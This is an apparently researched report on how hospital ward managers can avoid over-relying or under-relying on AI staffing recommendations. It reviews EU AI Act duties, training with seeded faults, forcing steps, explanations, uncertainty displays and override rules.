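Using advice well and knowing how well one has done are different skills, so this doesn't contradict Horowitz and Kahn. Suppose two ward managers each set the right staffing on 80 of 100 shifts with the software's help. The first thinks she got 85 right, and the second, who has taken several AI courses, thinks she got 95 right. Their decisions have been equally good so far, but the second manager will see less reason to check her next rota or ask a colleague about it.

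A course can make people more confident without improving their decisions. The Estonian pupils who read the longer text felt significantly better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but they handled its answers no better. They did not feel significantly better informed about its limitations, which they probably most needed to know to spot its errors. In the French study, pupils' questionnaire answers about generative AI and about how they monitor their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot.

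A hospital that evaluates a course by asking supervisors whether they feel more competent could therefore judge it a success even if it made their rotas worse. The hospital would learn more by giving supervisors a mix of good and bad recommendations and counting how many of each they accept.

### What EU law asks of employers

Employers in the European Union have legal reasons to train supervisors, even though the evidence for courses is weak. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The measures had to suit the staff's knowledge and experience and the setting where they used the system. The article did not prescribe a particular course or test. A 2026 amendment changed Article 4 and the dates when the Act's duties for high-risk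 systems start to apply, so employers should plan from the amended text. The details below also come from the 2024 version.

Article 14 applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires that their design enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard or override the output. Awareness alone may not prevent overreliance. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to evaluate a language model's output critically, but faulty suggestions still lowered their scores.

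Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A course alone would not meet this requirement. A ward manager who can recognise a bad recommendation, but has no budget for an extra nurse and no time to check the admissions list, arguably lacks both authority and support.

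Whether staffing software is high-risk depends mainly on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. In employment, these include systems intended to make decisions that affect the terms of working relationships, and systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. A tool that only forecasts that Thursday's late shift needs five nurses is probably not high-risk on a plain reading, because it uses no information about any particular nurse and assigns no tasks. The answer is less clear if the employer uses the forecast to cut people's contracted hours automatically, because this changes the terms on which they work.

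Software that recommends who should work is closer to the uses on the list. A hospital in the EU that used the Taiwanese scheduling system, which takes account of each nurse's fatigue and recent overtime, would have good reason to treat it as high-risk. The German prototype is harder to classify because it names the nurse whose shift should change but bases its advice on staffing gaps and scheduling rules. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, but not systems that profile individuals.

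Many products can both forecast demand and assign staff. A hospital might buy one for its forecasts, conclude that the high-risk rules don't apply, and switch on automatic assignment a year later. The hospital could then need trained overseers for software its managers have already used for a year.

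## Practice on simulated decisions with known outcomes

Supervisors may need practice as well as courses, but their ordinary work provides little of it. If staffing software is wrong on one shift in 50 and a ward manager decides on one shift a day, she will receive about seven wrong recommendations a year. If one kind of fault accounts for a seventh of these, she has about a 35% chance of not encountering it in a given year. When she does encounter it, she may never find out that the recommendation was wrong, because her staff will make up for a shortage.

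In a simulation based on past shifts, the instructor knows how many nurses each shift needed. A manager can make staffing decisions for 40 shifts in an afternoon, ten of them with seeded faults (deliberate errors in the tool's output), and learn the right answer after each one. She will then have seen more wrong recommendations than she would in a normal year, and will know which ones were wrong.

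None of the training experiments described here involved people who schedule staff. Most used a simulated control room, and most of their participants were engineering students.

### Hearing about failures and experiencing them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested whether it is enough to tell people that an automated aid can fail. They had 24 students run the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, and later excluded one student. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits automatically until something broke. An aid then raised an alarm, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds. They also had to record a value every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

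The students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day, they learned to use it, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and to check it. For half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during this training. For the other half, it failed to report two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults.

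In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked this fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The second group also watched more closely while no alarm was showing, clicking about 19 times a minute compared with 14 for the first group.

When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, with 22% and 18% overlooking it. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test what the second had learned in training. The training therefore helped by letting the first failure happen during practice, where it did no harm. Without such training, a ward manager first sees the aid fail when a real shift has too few nurses. The groups had only about a dozen students each, so the percentages are rough, but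 the difference at the first miss is too large to be explained by chance.

A larger experiment in the same kind of simulator tested wrong diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, warned all 88 students that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check it. For half of them, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all of them, it then diagnosed either 5 or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before, 9 followed this wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had. That difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only 11 mistakes. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

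These findings qualify the claim in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Experiencing the aid's failures clearly reduced the bias, although some people still made mistakes. Parasuraman and Manzey also write that simple practice does not overcome complacency, which fits the experiments because practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check it.

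### Practice with one kind of fault

At the end of the test, Bahner and colleagues had the aid give a wrong diagnosis, which no student had seen in training. About 74% of the students followed it, split almost equally between the two groups. Practice with missed alarms had made students watch the system more closely when the aid was silent, but it had not made them check the aid's diagnoses. Both groups looked at only about 60% of the readings relevant to a diagnosis.

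In a 2006 experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, people who had seen an automated aid give wrong diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail. But they did not watch the system more closely when no alarm was showing.

A later experiment suggests that the limit remains a week after training. Each of 45 people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was reliable, missed faults or misdiagnosed them. A week later, they all worked for three hours with an aid that both missed and misdiagnosed faults. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults were very prone to automation bias when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis.

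Bahner and colleagues point out that this is partly good news, because people did not distrust the whole aid when one function failed. Lee and See call this specificity. It is a problem when training leaves out a function that also fails. A ward manager who has practised only on recommendations with wrong numbers may learn to question the numbers, yet still not check a night shift because the software raised no warning about it. Her practice should include both wrong numbers and missed warnings.

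The experiments don't show how narrowly people apply what they have learned. Practice with a forecast that doesn't account for a closed ward may help a manager spot one that counts planned operations twice, since both produce a wrong number. But it may not help, because the manager would have to check different information to find each error.

Some people also check without taking in what they see. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, 5 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked what the readings had shown, 4 of the 5 could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had this problem.

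Training that rewards a manager for opening the admissions list may teach her to open it without reading it. It would be better to ask her to write down how many patients she expects from surgery, because she can't do that without reading the list.

### How long the effect lasts

Correct recommendations can undo what people learn from failures. Reichenbach and colleagues suggest that someone who skips a check and suffers no harm has saved effort, so she may be more likely to skip the next one. The more reliable the tool is, the longer this can go on.

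In their own experiment, however, students who saw the aid fail at the start kept checking it even as their trust recovered. They lost much of their trust in the aid, then regained most of it over the next 20 correct diagnoses. Throughout the session they opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure. A hospital would want its managers to do the same, trusting good software again but still checking it.

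The session lasted only about two hours, though. In the experiment with a one-week gap, differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the test. None of these experiments tested people more than a week after training. A ward manager whose software is wrong on one shift in 50 will get a wrong recommendation every seven weeks on average, so she would have to keep checking through much longer runs of good recommendations than the students did. A hospital could test whether she does by giving her a few new practice shifts with planted errors after one month, three months and six months.

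### Choosing examples that show when to defer

A random set of failures is an inefficient way to learn where a tool is weak. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, propose a way to pick a small set of practice cases that shows people when to use a model's answer and when to use their own. In this example-based onboarding, people complete the cases before they start working with the model.

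The method assumes that a person starts with a rough rule, such as using the model whenever she feels unsure. It also assumes that after a practice case, she applies its lesson to cases that seem similar and keeps her old rule for everything else. The similar cases form a region around the practice case.

The software chooses the cases as follows:

1. It takes past cases with known answers that the model did not train on. It labels each one "defer" if the person's expected loss is at least as large as the model's, and "decide yourself" otherwise. The loss can be any measure of how bad a mistake is.
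2. For each possible practice case, and each possible size of the region around it, it calculates how much the total loss would fall if the person applied the lesson to the whole region.
3. It adds the case and region that reduce the loss most, then repeats the calculation until the set is large enough.

A region qualifies only if at least a fraction α of its cases have the same label as the practice case. If α is 1, the lesson has no exceptions in the past data. A lower α allows larger regions, so the lesson covers more cases but is less dependable.

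The example below uses invented figures to show how this would work for a ward manager who accepts every recommendation. Errors are measured in nurses per shift.

| Kind of shift | Number of shifts | Tool's average error | Manager's average error | Total error avoided if she decides herself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public holiday | 20 | 4 | 2 | 40 |
| Friday | 60 | 2 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Neighbouring ward closed | 5 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

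The first practice case would be a public holiday. The tool makes its worst errors when the neighbouring ward is closed, but closures are too rare for that case to come first. The order changes if shortages are weighted more heavily than surpluses. Suppose the errors on closure days are all shortages, weighted at three units per nurse, and the other errors are all surpluses, weighted at one. Learning about closures would then reduce the weighted error by 60 units, and that case would come first.

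During onboarding, the person answers each case and sees how she and the model did. She also sees what the cases in the region have in common, and cases from either side of its boundary, for which the right choice differs. She then writes a rule in her own words. A ward manager might write, "Work it out yourself on public holidays, but not on the days around them." Mozannar and colleagues suggest that an organisation could turn such notes into guidelines.

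In a test of the method, crowd workers answered questions about written passages with the help of an AI system. About half of those who completed the teaching phase correctly worked out where the system made its errors, and their performance improved. The other half did not, even with examples chosen to teach this. The successful workers may have been more attentive or more able to begin with, so comparing them with the rest could exaggerate the effect of the teaching. A hospital that used the method should read the rules its managers write and give more examples to those who drew the wrong lesson.

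The method requires data on the size of a manager's errors on each kind of shift, and few hospitals record her numbers before she sees the software's. It also assumes that her skill stays the same and that she and the software treat much the same shifts as similar. She may instead group shifts by who is on duty, which the software might not take into account. A hospital without enough data could choose the examples by hand. Mozannar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which seven hand-picked examples made crowd workers better at detecting an AI system's failures on questions about images.

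### A practice exercise for ward managers

The following exercise illustrates how a hospital could combine these ideas. It has not been tested.

The hospital selects 40 late and night shifts from the past two years and removes names and dates so that managers can't rely on remembering what happened. For each shift, it collects what a manager could have known when she set the rota, such as the admissions list, the operating list and notes of phone calls. Without the notes, the exercise would teach managers that they know nothing the software doesn't. A few shifts should include a fact that the software lacked, such as a surgeon's remark that the list would run long, so that managers also practise correcting an otherwise sound forecast.

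The instructor then seeds faults of known types:

| Seeded fault | What the manager sees | Where she could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast ignores patients diverted from a closed ward | 5 nurses recommended, 7 needed | Notice of ward closures |
| Forecast counts planned operations twice | 8 nurses recommended, 6 needed | Operating list |
| Conversion leaves out one-to-one supervision | 6 nurses recommended, 7 needed | Patient notes |
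| Staff list includes a nurse who has left | A full rota and no warning | Current staff list |
| Tool fails to check for ventilator skills | A full night shift and no warning | Record of qualifications |

The first three faults can lead to commission errors, and the last two to omission errors. One fault makes the recommendation too high, so a manager who always adds a nurse won't do well.

It helps to prepare each shift in two versions, one with the original recommendation and one with a fault, as Dusunceli Atman and colleagues did with their breast cases. The hospital can then randomly assign each manager to one of two sets of shifts, so nobody sees both versions of a shift.

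For each shift, the manager writes down how many nurses she thinks it needs, sees the software's recommendation, then makes a final decision and notes the fact that decided it. The screen then shows how many nurses the shift needed, based on the recorded minutes of care and an allowance for breaks. Suppose she writes 7, the software recommends 5, she settles on 6 and the shift needed 7. The instructor can tell her that the forecast ignored patients from the closed ward, and that she should have corrected that error instead of splitting the difference.

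Actual demand is an imperfect standard for a single shift. A recommendation of six nurses can be sound and still turn out too low because three patients deteriorated without warning. A manager would be wrong to distrust the software because of that shift. The hospital could also ask two experienced managers to agree beforehand on the best staffing level given what anyone could have known at the time. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues used the joint judgment of two radiologists in this way. The exercise would show managers both actual demand and the agreed staffing level, but score them against the agreed level.

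Managers should know that the exercise contains deliberate faults, or they may later blame the real software for them. It is less clear whether they should know which kinds to expect. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (Van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar comparison in aviation, in which 45 pilots trained in a flight simulator to diagnose autopilot failures. The groups differed in whether the pilots knew about the failures beforehand and how much guidance they received. A hospital could divide its managers in the same way and compare how many new faults each group catches.

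The score needs to include both the share of faults the manager catches and the share of sound recommendations she accepts. If it counted only the faults caught, a manager could get a perfect score by rejecting every recommendation.

### What ten faults can show about a manager

A manager who catches 6 of 10 faults could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere from 31% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval). An improvement from catching 4 faults before training to 7 afterwards could easily be luck. With five kinds of fault, she sees each kind only twice, so the exercise can't show which kinds she tends to miss.

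Her score for accepting sound recommendations is also uncertain. Accepting 27 of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 74% to 97%. Over a year with 343 sound recommendations, she might wrongly reject anywhere from 12 to 88.

Such a test is more useful for judging the training than for judging an individual manager. If 20 managers together catch 120 of 200 faults, the interval shrinks to about 53% to 67%. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because one person's results tend to resemble each other. To find out whether the training improved results, the hospital would also need to choose some managers at random to take the same test without the training.

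The hospital can learn more about each manager by recording how she checks all 40 recommendations. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, students who caught the aid's wrong diagnosis had looked at an average of 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. How thoroughly students checked while the aid was working well therefore partly predicted whether they would catch its mistake. But some of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had also checked everything, so a record of what a manager opens can't replace the seeded faults.

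### Too many faults and too much suspicion

One in four recommendations in the exercise is faulty, compared with one in 50 on the ward. The higher fault rate makes practice efficient, but it can also make harmful training look successful. Suppose training raises the share of faults a manager catches from 40% to 70%, and the share of sound recommendations she wrongly rejects from 5% to 10%. The table shows the effect in the exercise and in a year of work.

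| | Faulty recommendations | Extra faults caught | Sound recommendations | Extra wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise of 40 shifts | 10 | 3 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Year of 350 shifts | 7 | 2.1 | 343 | 17 |

In the exercise, the supervisor catches two more faults for each additional sound recommendation she rejects, but at work she rejects about eight more sound recommendations for each additional fault she catches. The training would be worthwhile only if missing a fault did more than eight times as much harm as rejecting a sound recommendation.

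The instructor should therefore tell managers the software's real error rate and end the exercise with a long run of mostly sound recommendations. Managers also need to learn that when they doubt a recommendation, they should check it first. Even if the recommendation turns out to be sound, three minutes of a manager's time costs much less than a surplus nurse.

Even so, failures can affect trust more than they should. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reviews research on how people adjust their trust and reports that an automated system's failures have a much stronger effect than its successes. The International Communication Association's *Humans less likely to return to an automated advisor* (2016) describes an experiment much closer to staffing, in which Prahl and Van Swol asked people to forecast scheduling for hospital operating rooms, an unfamiliar task. After bad advice,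 participants were less likely to return to an automated adviser than to a human one. The experiment did not train anyone, but it shows that a badly designed exercise might make supervisors less willing to use AI recommendations.

The spacecraft experiments may make suspicion look less harmful than it would be on a ward, because students in the simulator could settle doubts about a diagnosis by checking the readings. A ward manager who doubts a forecast can read the admissions list and still be unsure, so she may reject the recommendation to be safe. Showing her at the end of the practice how often the software and her own first numbers were close to the right staffing might help her see the software's failures in proportion, though Dietvorst and colleagues' participants often avoided the model even after such a comparison.

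Practice may also help managers keep skills they no longer use. A manager who accepts recommendations for a year may become slower or less accurate when the software is down. In another experiment with the spacecraft simulator, people whose aid also carried out the repairs did not get better at stabilising the system by hand, while people who had to do some of this work themselves did. All of them kept improving at diagnosing faults, even though the aid suggested diagnoses. This suggests that people lose practice mainly in the steps that a tool does entirely for them. The experiment lasted hours, so it can't show what happens over a year, but software that writes a whole rota probably poses a greater risk to managers' skills than software that comments on a manager's draft. In the exercise, a manager has to set her own staffing number for each shift, which gives her practice at working without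 advice.

### When the software changes

What a manager learns about the software's weaknesses can become outdated. Mozannar and colleagues note that people have to update their understanding of when to rely on an AI whenever it changes. Suppose a manager has learned in training to add two nurses when the neighbouring ward closes. The developers then give the model data on closures, and it starts to add the two nurses itself. If nobody tells her, she will still add two more, as she was trained to, and the ward will be overstaffed.

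The software can also get worse even when nobody has changed it. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, review AI tools for treating severe infections. They warn of model drift, in which a model becomes less accurate as record-keeping, clinical practice and the mix of patients change. Staffing forecasts depend on the same things. If a ward starts to take patients straight from intensive care, a model trained on the ward's earlier patients may recommend too few nurses on shifts where it used to be reliable.

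After each software update, managers would need to repeat only part of the exercise. The hospital could run the old and new versions on the same past shifts and pick the five or ten where the recommendation changed most. Practicing on these, and then seeing how many nurses each shift needed, would show a manager which of her habits to drop. To catch drift, the hospital could compare recent recommendations with recorded care minutes every few months and add practice shifts wherever the errors have grown.

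## Changes to the screen and to the rules for overriding

Practice takes managers away from the ward, and they have to repeat part of it whenever the software changes. A hospital can instead change what the screen shows or what a manager has to do to override a recommendation. None of the experiments described here tested staffing recommendations. In most of them, online workers or students chose ingredients, solved mazes, judged skin images or forecast product sales.

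### Deciding or waiting before seeing the advice

A manager who sees the AI's recommendation of five nurses before she has thought about the shift may never form her own view. A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" serve the same purpose, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

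Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They analysed the answers of 199 online workers, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient three times in four. In one version, people answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison group used screens that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

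When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary screens and 48% with the forcing steps. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the ordinary screens and 27% with the forcing steps, compared with 49% for people without AI. The forcing steps therefore undid a little less than half of the drop in accuracy.

Over all the questions, however, the two kinds of screen did about equally well (56% and 57% right). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the forcing steps appear to have lowered accuracy on the correct suggestions from about 72% to 67%. This loss is calculated from rounded averages and could be due to chance. If it is real, it would outweigh the benefit of forcing steps when the tool is rarely wrong. With a tool that is wrong on one shift in 50, over 100 shifts the forcing step would lead a manager to make about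 0.4 more right decisions when the tool is wrong and about 5 fewer when it is right.

People rated the forcing versions as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a 5-point scale), but they did not find the task harder. They also trusted the system slightly less and were slightly less willing to use it often, though these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. If a hospital lets managers vote on which screen to use, they could choose the one on which they miss the most errors.

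Buçinca and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that forcing steps mostly help people who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people found the right ingredient to remove 21 percentage points more often with a forcing step, and the others did so 17 points more often. The groups differed more clearly when they also had to choose the best replacement.

The three steps did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. But on a ward, a manager who has to wait 30 seconds may answer an email instead of thinking about staffing. If she decides first, her draft gives the hospital a record of her own judgment, which it needs to measure reliance.

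Later findings on how well forcing steps work are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list them among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatry. This was particularly true for people who get less enjoyment from effortful thinking.

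Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the steps only where they are likely to improve the decision. A ward manager might have to enter her own number before seeing the recommendation for public holidays and ward closures, but see it immediately for an ordinary Tuesday. This would limit the extra work, but she would not be asked for her own number on a Tuesday when only she knows about late surgery.

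### Explanations that make checking easier

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) assumes, like Dell'Acqua's model, that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. An explanation should then reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI system suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. The highlighting reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, where finding the way without help took the most effort, but made no clear difference in small and medium ones. When the explanation was a list of directions instead, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no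 explanation.

In a small follow-up, the path turned blue wherever it had gone through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

The mazes were unusually well suited to explanations because every wrong suggestion came with a path that crossed a wall, so anyone who traced the path would find the error. But an explanation of a staffing forecast can look consistent even when the software has no data on Thursday's late surgery. Developers also cannot mark that error in blue, because software that could detect the missing surgery could also include it in the forecast.

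A list of the facts behind the forecast would be more useful. If the screen shows "planned admissions: 12, from surgery: 0", a manager who knows that six patients are coming from surgery can see in seconds that the forecast omits them. The German prototype's explanations contained no such facts.

### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

An explanation may persuade people to accept advice without helping them check it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people correct wrong advice. Adding such explanations is an improvement if the tool is usually right and managers reject too many of its recommendations, but it doesn't protect against the tool's errors.

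Other recent experiments show that an explanation's effect depends on who reads it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people made a choice and could switch after seeing an AI suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations led people without AI experience to switch to it 73.3% of the time. People with AI experience switched to wrong suggestions most often when they saw bar charts (59.0%). They did better with text, switching to 36.9% of wrong suggestions and 51.1% of right ones.

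Written reasoning may also weaken the protection that expertise gives. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When a wrong AI answer appeared without an explanation, tutors repeated the mistake 66.0% of the time and online workers 75.5%. With written reasoning, the tutors no longer had a significant advantage. The groups did not differ significantly without AI either, so this is only a hint. It is still a reason to include experienced managers as well as new ones when testing staffing software that writes fluent justifications.

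Explanations can also reduce needless changes. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting research, cites a 1999 experiment by Goodwin and Fildes in which explaining the reasoning behind a statistical forecast improved people's adjustments when past demand followed a simple pattern.

### Showing how uncertain the software is

German ward managers often misread the shaded bands around a forecast. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested other formats on 50 people with no training in skin cancer diagnosis. For each of 15 skin images, participants made a judgment, saw an AI system's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was right about 12 of the images.

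One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage, and a third saw a percentage corrected to match more closely how often the AI was right. The fourth saw the corrected figure as a count, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar images benign and that 51 of those would actually be benign. The table covers decisions where the person and the AI initially disagreed.

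| Display | Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | Switched more often when the AI was more confident | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 8 of 18 (44%) | No | Not asked |
| Percentage | 12 of 24 (50%) | No | 3.31 |
| Corrected percentage | 14 of 23 (61%) | No | 3.77 |
| Count out of 100 | 12 of 21 (57%) | Yes | 3.54 |

Only people who saw counts relied on the AI more when it was more confident, although they did not feel they understood the display better than the others did. The count also seemed to limit false reassurance. When a person and the AI agreed on a wrong answer, the person's confidence rose by an average of 13 points out of 100 if they saw only the answer, but fell by 2.5 if they also saw the count.

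No format significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice. One likely reason is that the AI was sometimes confident when it was wrong. It was 94% confident that one cancer was benign, though 86% of participants had first judged that image correctly. Anyone who trusted that figure would have had good reason to give up the right answer. With only about a dozen people per format, the experiment could also have missed a real difference.

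A count would suit staffing software because managers need to know how likely a shift is to run short. Suppose the screen shows that five nurses were enough on 70 of 100 similar shifts. The shift then has a 30% chance of needing a sixth, so the manager should add one if a shortage does three times as much harm as a surplus. Nobody seems to have tested this wording with ward managers, and the count would still leave out anything missing from the data.

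Cues about accuracy can still improve decisions, as they did in the 2026 trial of AI-trained physicians.

### Requiring a reason for each override

Employers can also change the rules for overriding. Goodwin (2000) tested three ways to improve how people use statistical forecasts when special events sometimes disturb the usual pattern. One made the statistical forecast the default, so that people had to ask explicitly to change it. Another required them to record a reason for each change. Both led to better use of the forecasts and greater accuracy.

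These rules make it less convenient to change a recommendation, which helps people who make too many changes. Forecasters in earlier research often changed reliable forecasts for no good reason. A hospital whose managers already approve nearly every recommendation has the opposite problem, and these rules could make it worse.

A calculation shows how. When a missing nurse costs 3 units and a surplus nurse costs 1, a manager should add a nurse if the chance *p* that the shift needs her is above 25%. Now suppose the manager must write a reason if she adds the nurse but not if she accepts the recommendation, and that writing it feels to her like a cost of 0.5 units. She will add the nurse only when

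3*p* > (1 − *p*) + 0.5

so *p* has to be above 37.5%. On shifts where she puts the chance at 30%, she will now accept a number that she thinks is too low. The record will show fewer overrides, and the hospital may conclude that managers have learned to trust the software.

The distortion disappears if she has to give a reason whichever choice she makes, because the 0.5 then appears on both sides. Asking for a reason on every shift would take too long, but the software could pick shifts at random and tell her before she decides. If she overrides 14 recommendations in 100 and each reason takes two minutes, the ordinary rule takes 28 minutes of her time. Asking about 14 random shifts takes just as long and doesn't favour acceptance, but the developers would see reasons for only about one override in seven. For the rest, she could pick a reason from a short list in a few seconds. None of the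 studies described here tested such a rule.

### Limiting the size of changes

Many overrides are too small to be worth the effort. *The difficult step in effecting forecasting process change (1 of 2)* (2020), a blog post from the software company SAS, reports Fildes and Goodwin's study of a supply-chain company. Only 51.3% of the forecast adjustments there improved accuracy, and under 45% of the smallest ones did. This seems to support blocking small changes.

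Goodwin, Fildes and colleagues (2011), in *Restrictiveness and guidance in support systems*, tested that rule on people forecasting sales of products on promotion. The restriction reduced unnecessary adjustments, but it also discouraged useful ones and led people to make others too large, which made forecasts less accurate. The same could happen on a ward. If the software refuses changes of fewer than two nurses, a manager who needs one more has to choose between none and two.

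Advice on when to adjust did no better. It encouraged people to use the system in more desirable ways, but they often ignored it and found it less acceptable than the restriction.

An upper limit on changes, like those Dietvorst and colleagues tested, causes trouble only when the manager knows something that justifies a larger change. The hospital could let her exceed the limit if she names the missing fact, such as the late surgery. This also seems to be untested.

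### Asking only for what the software doesn't know

Under another rule, the manager states how much the software should adjust its number of nurses for facts it doesn't use, rather than how many nurses the shift needs. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* calls this answer a private information adjustment and shows mathematically that using it as an input gives more accurate predictions than using the manager's full forecast.

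Asking managers only about what the software doesn't know can work better than asking for a full forecast, because people are inconsistent. Suppose the software calculates from the admissions list that a shift needs 8 nurses, but only the manager knows that late surgery will create work for 2 more. If the software asks her for a full forecast, she has to assess the admissions list herself. If she misjudges that part as 7, she will answer 9, and the software will infer that the surgery adds only 1 nurse. If it asks her only about the surgery, she will answer 2, and the shift will get the 10 nurses it needs.

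The advantage grows with the random error people make when they process information the software already has. It shrinks as their estimates of the private information become more erratic, and it disappears for a perfectly consistent forecaster. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

Goodwin's third method seems to conflict with this result. He asked people for an adjustment to the statistical forecast instead of a revised forecast, and this worked less well than his other two methods. The wording may explain the difference. A request for any adjustment invites people to correct a number that feels low, whereas the private information question asks for a specific missing fact. That question can also be split into parts, such as how many extra patients the manager expects and how many minutes of care each will need. *Forecasting* reports an experiment in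 which splitting the size of an adjustment into easier judgments improved accuracy.

The software can also learn how much a manager's judgment is worth. The method in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) works in three steps:

1. It sorts past cases into groups within which an algorithm cannot tell the cases apart.
2. In each group, it fits a line that relates the expert's predictions to what happened.
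3. For a new case, it finds the right group and uses that group's line to turn the expert's prediction into a final one.

Suppose a hospital has 60 past late shifts that its data can't distinguish. When the manager said a shift needed 8 nurses, it needed 8 on average, and when she said 10, it needed 9.2. The software should therefore recommend 1.2 more nurses when she says 10 than when she says 8. If both sets of shifts had needed 8 on average, her number would have added no information about this kind of shift. The method therefore also tests whether managers know something useful, which an override rate cannot do.

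*Beyond AI advice* (2026) likewise reports that combining independent judgments from people and AI improves accuracy. The drawback of both methods is that the manager is still responsible for the shift even though the final decision is determined by a formula.

### Enforcement and accountability

Enforcing every recommendation ends under-reliance, but it also puts all of the tool's errors into effect. Whether it improves decisions depends on the manager being overruled. In the earlier example of 100 shifts, the tool was right on 85, so enforcement would improve the results of the manager who was right on 79 with the tool's advice but worsen those of the manager who was right on 91. Amazon has planned to enforce staffing recommendations, but none of the research described here compares enforced staffing with staffing that managers can override. The nearest evidence is the car-parts experiment,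 in which ignoring merchants' overrides raised total profit but lost money on new products.

When managers make the final staffing decision, employers can hold them accountable for the outcome (how the shift went) or for the process (how they reached the decision). Outcomes are an unreliable measure of staffing decisions, since a careless rota may cause no problems on a quiet night. Managers judged only on outcomes also have a reason to add a nurse to every shift, because shortages are easier to see than surpluses.

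The evidence on outcomes comes from other fields and is mixed. In flight simulations by Mosier and colleagues, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people solving the hardest mazes relied less on wrong suggestions when each right answer earned a larger bonus. A bonus for right answers differs from having to justify a decision, and mazes have a right answer that everyone can see afterwards.

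None of the studies described here compared accountability for process with accountability for outcome among people who use automated advice. In principle, process is the fairer standard, because a manager controls whether she compares the forecast with the admissions list. But she may tick a box without making the comparison, so the hospital would have to ask for a figure found only in the list.

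Hill warns that the assumptions behind the number can be lost before it reaches the supervisor. If they are, neither kind of accountability will help her catch an error.

### How these changes compare with training

No experiment described here compared a screen change with training on the same task, so the figures below come from different people making different decisions. They are useful mainly for showing the drawbacks of each approach and what researchers have not measured.

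| Measure | Acceptance of errors | Effect on use of good advice | Time needed | Longest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps | Followed 48% of wrong suggestions, compared with 64% | Accuracy possibly 5 points lower | Seconds to minutes per decision | One session |
| Highlighted explanation | Lower, on the hardest mazes only | Total accuracy higher on the hardest mazes | Little, if it speeds up checking | One session |
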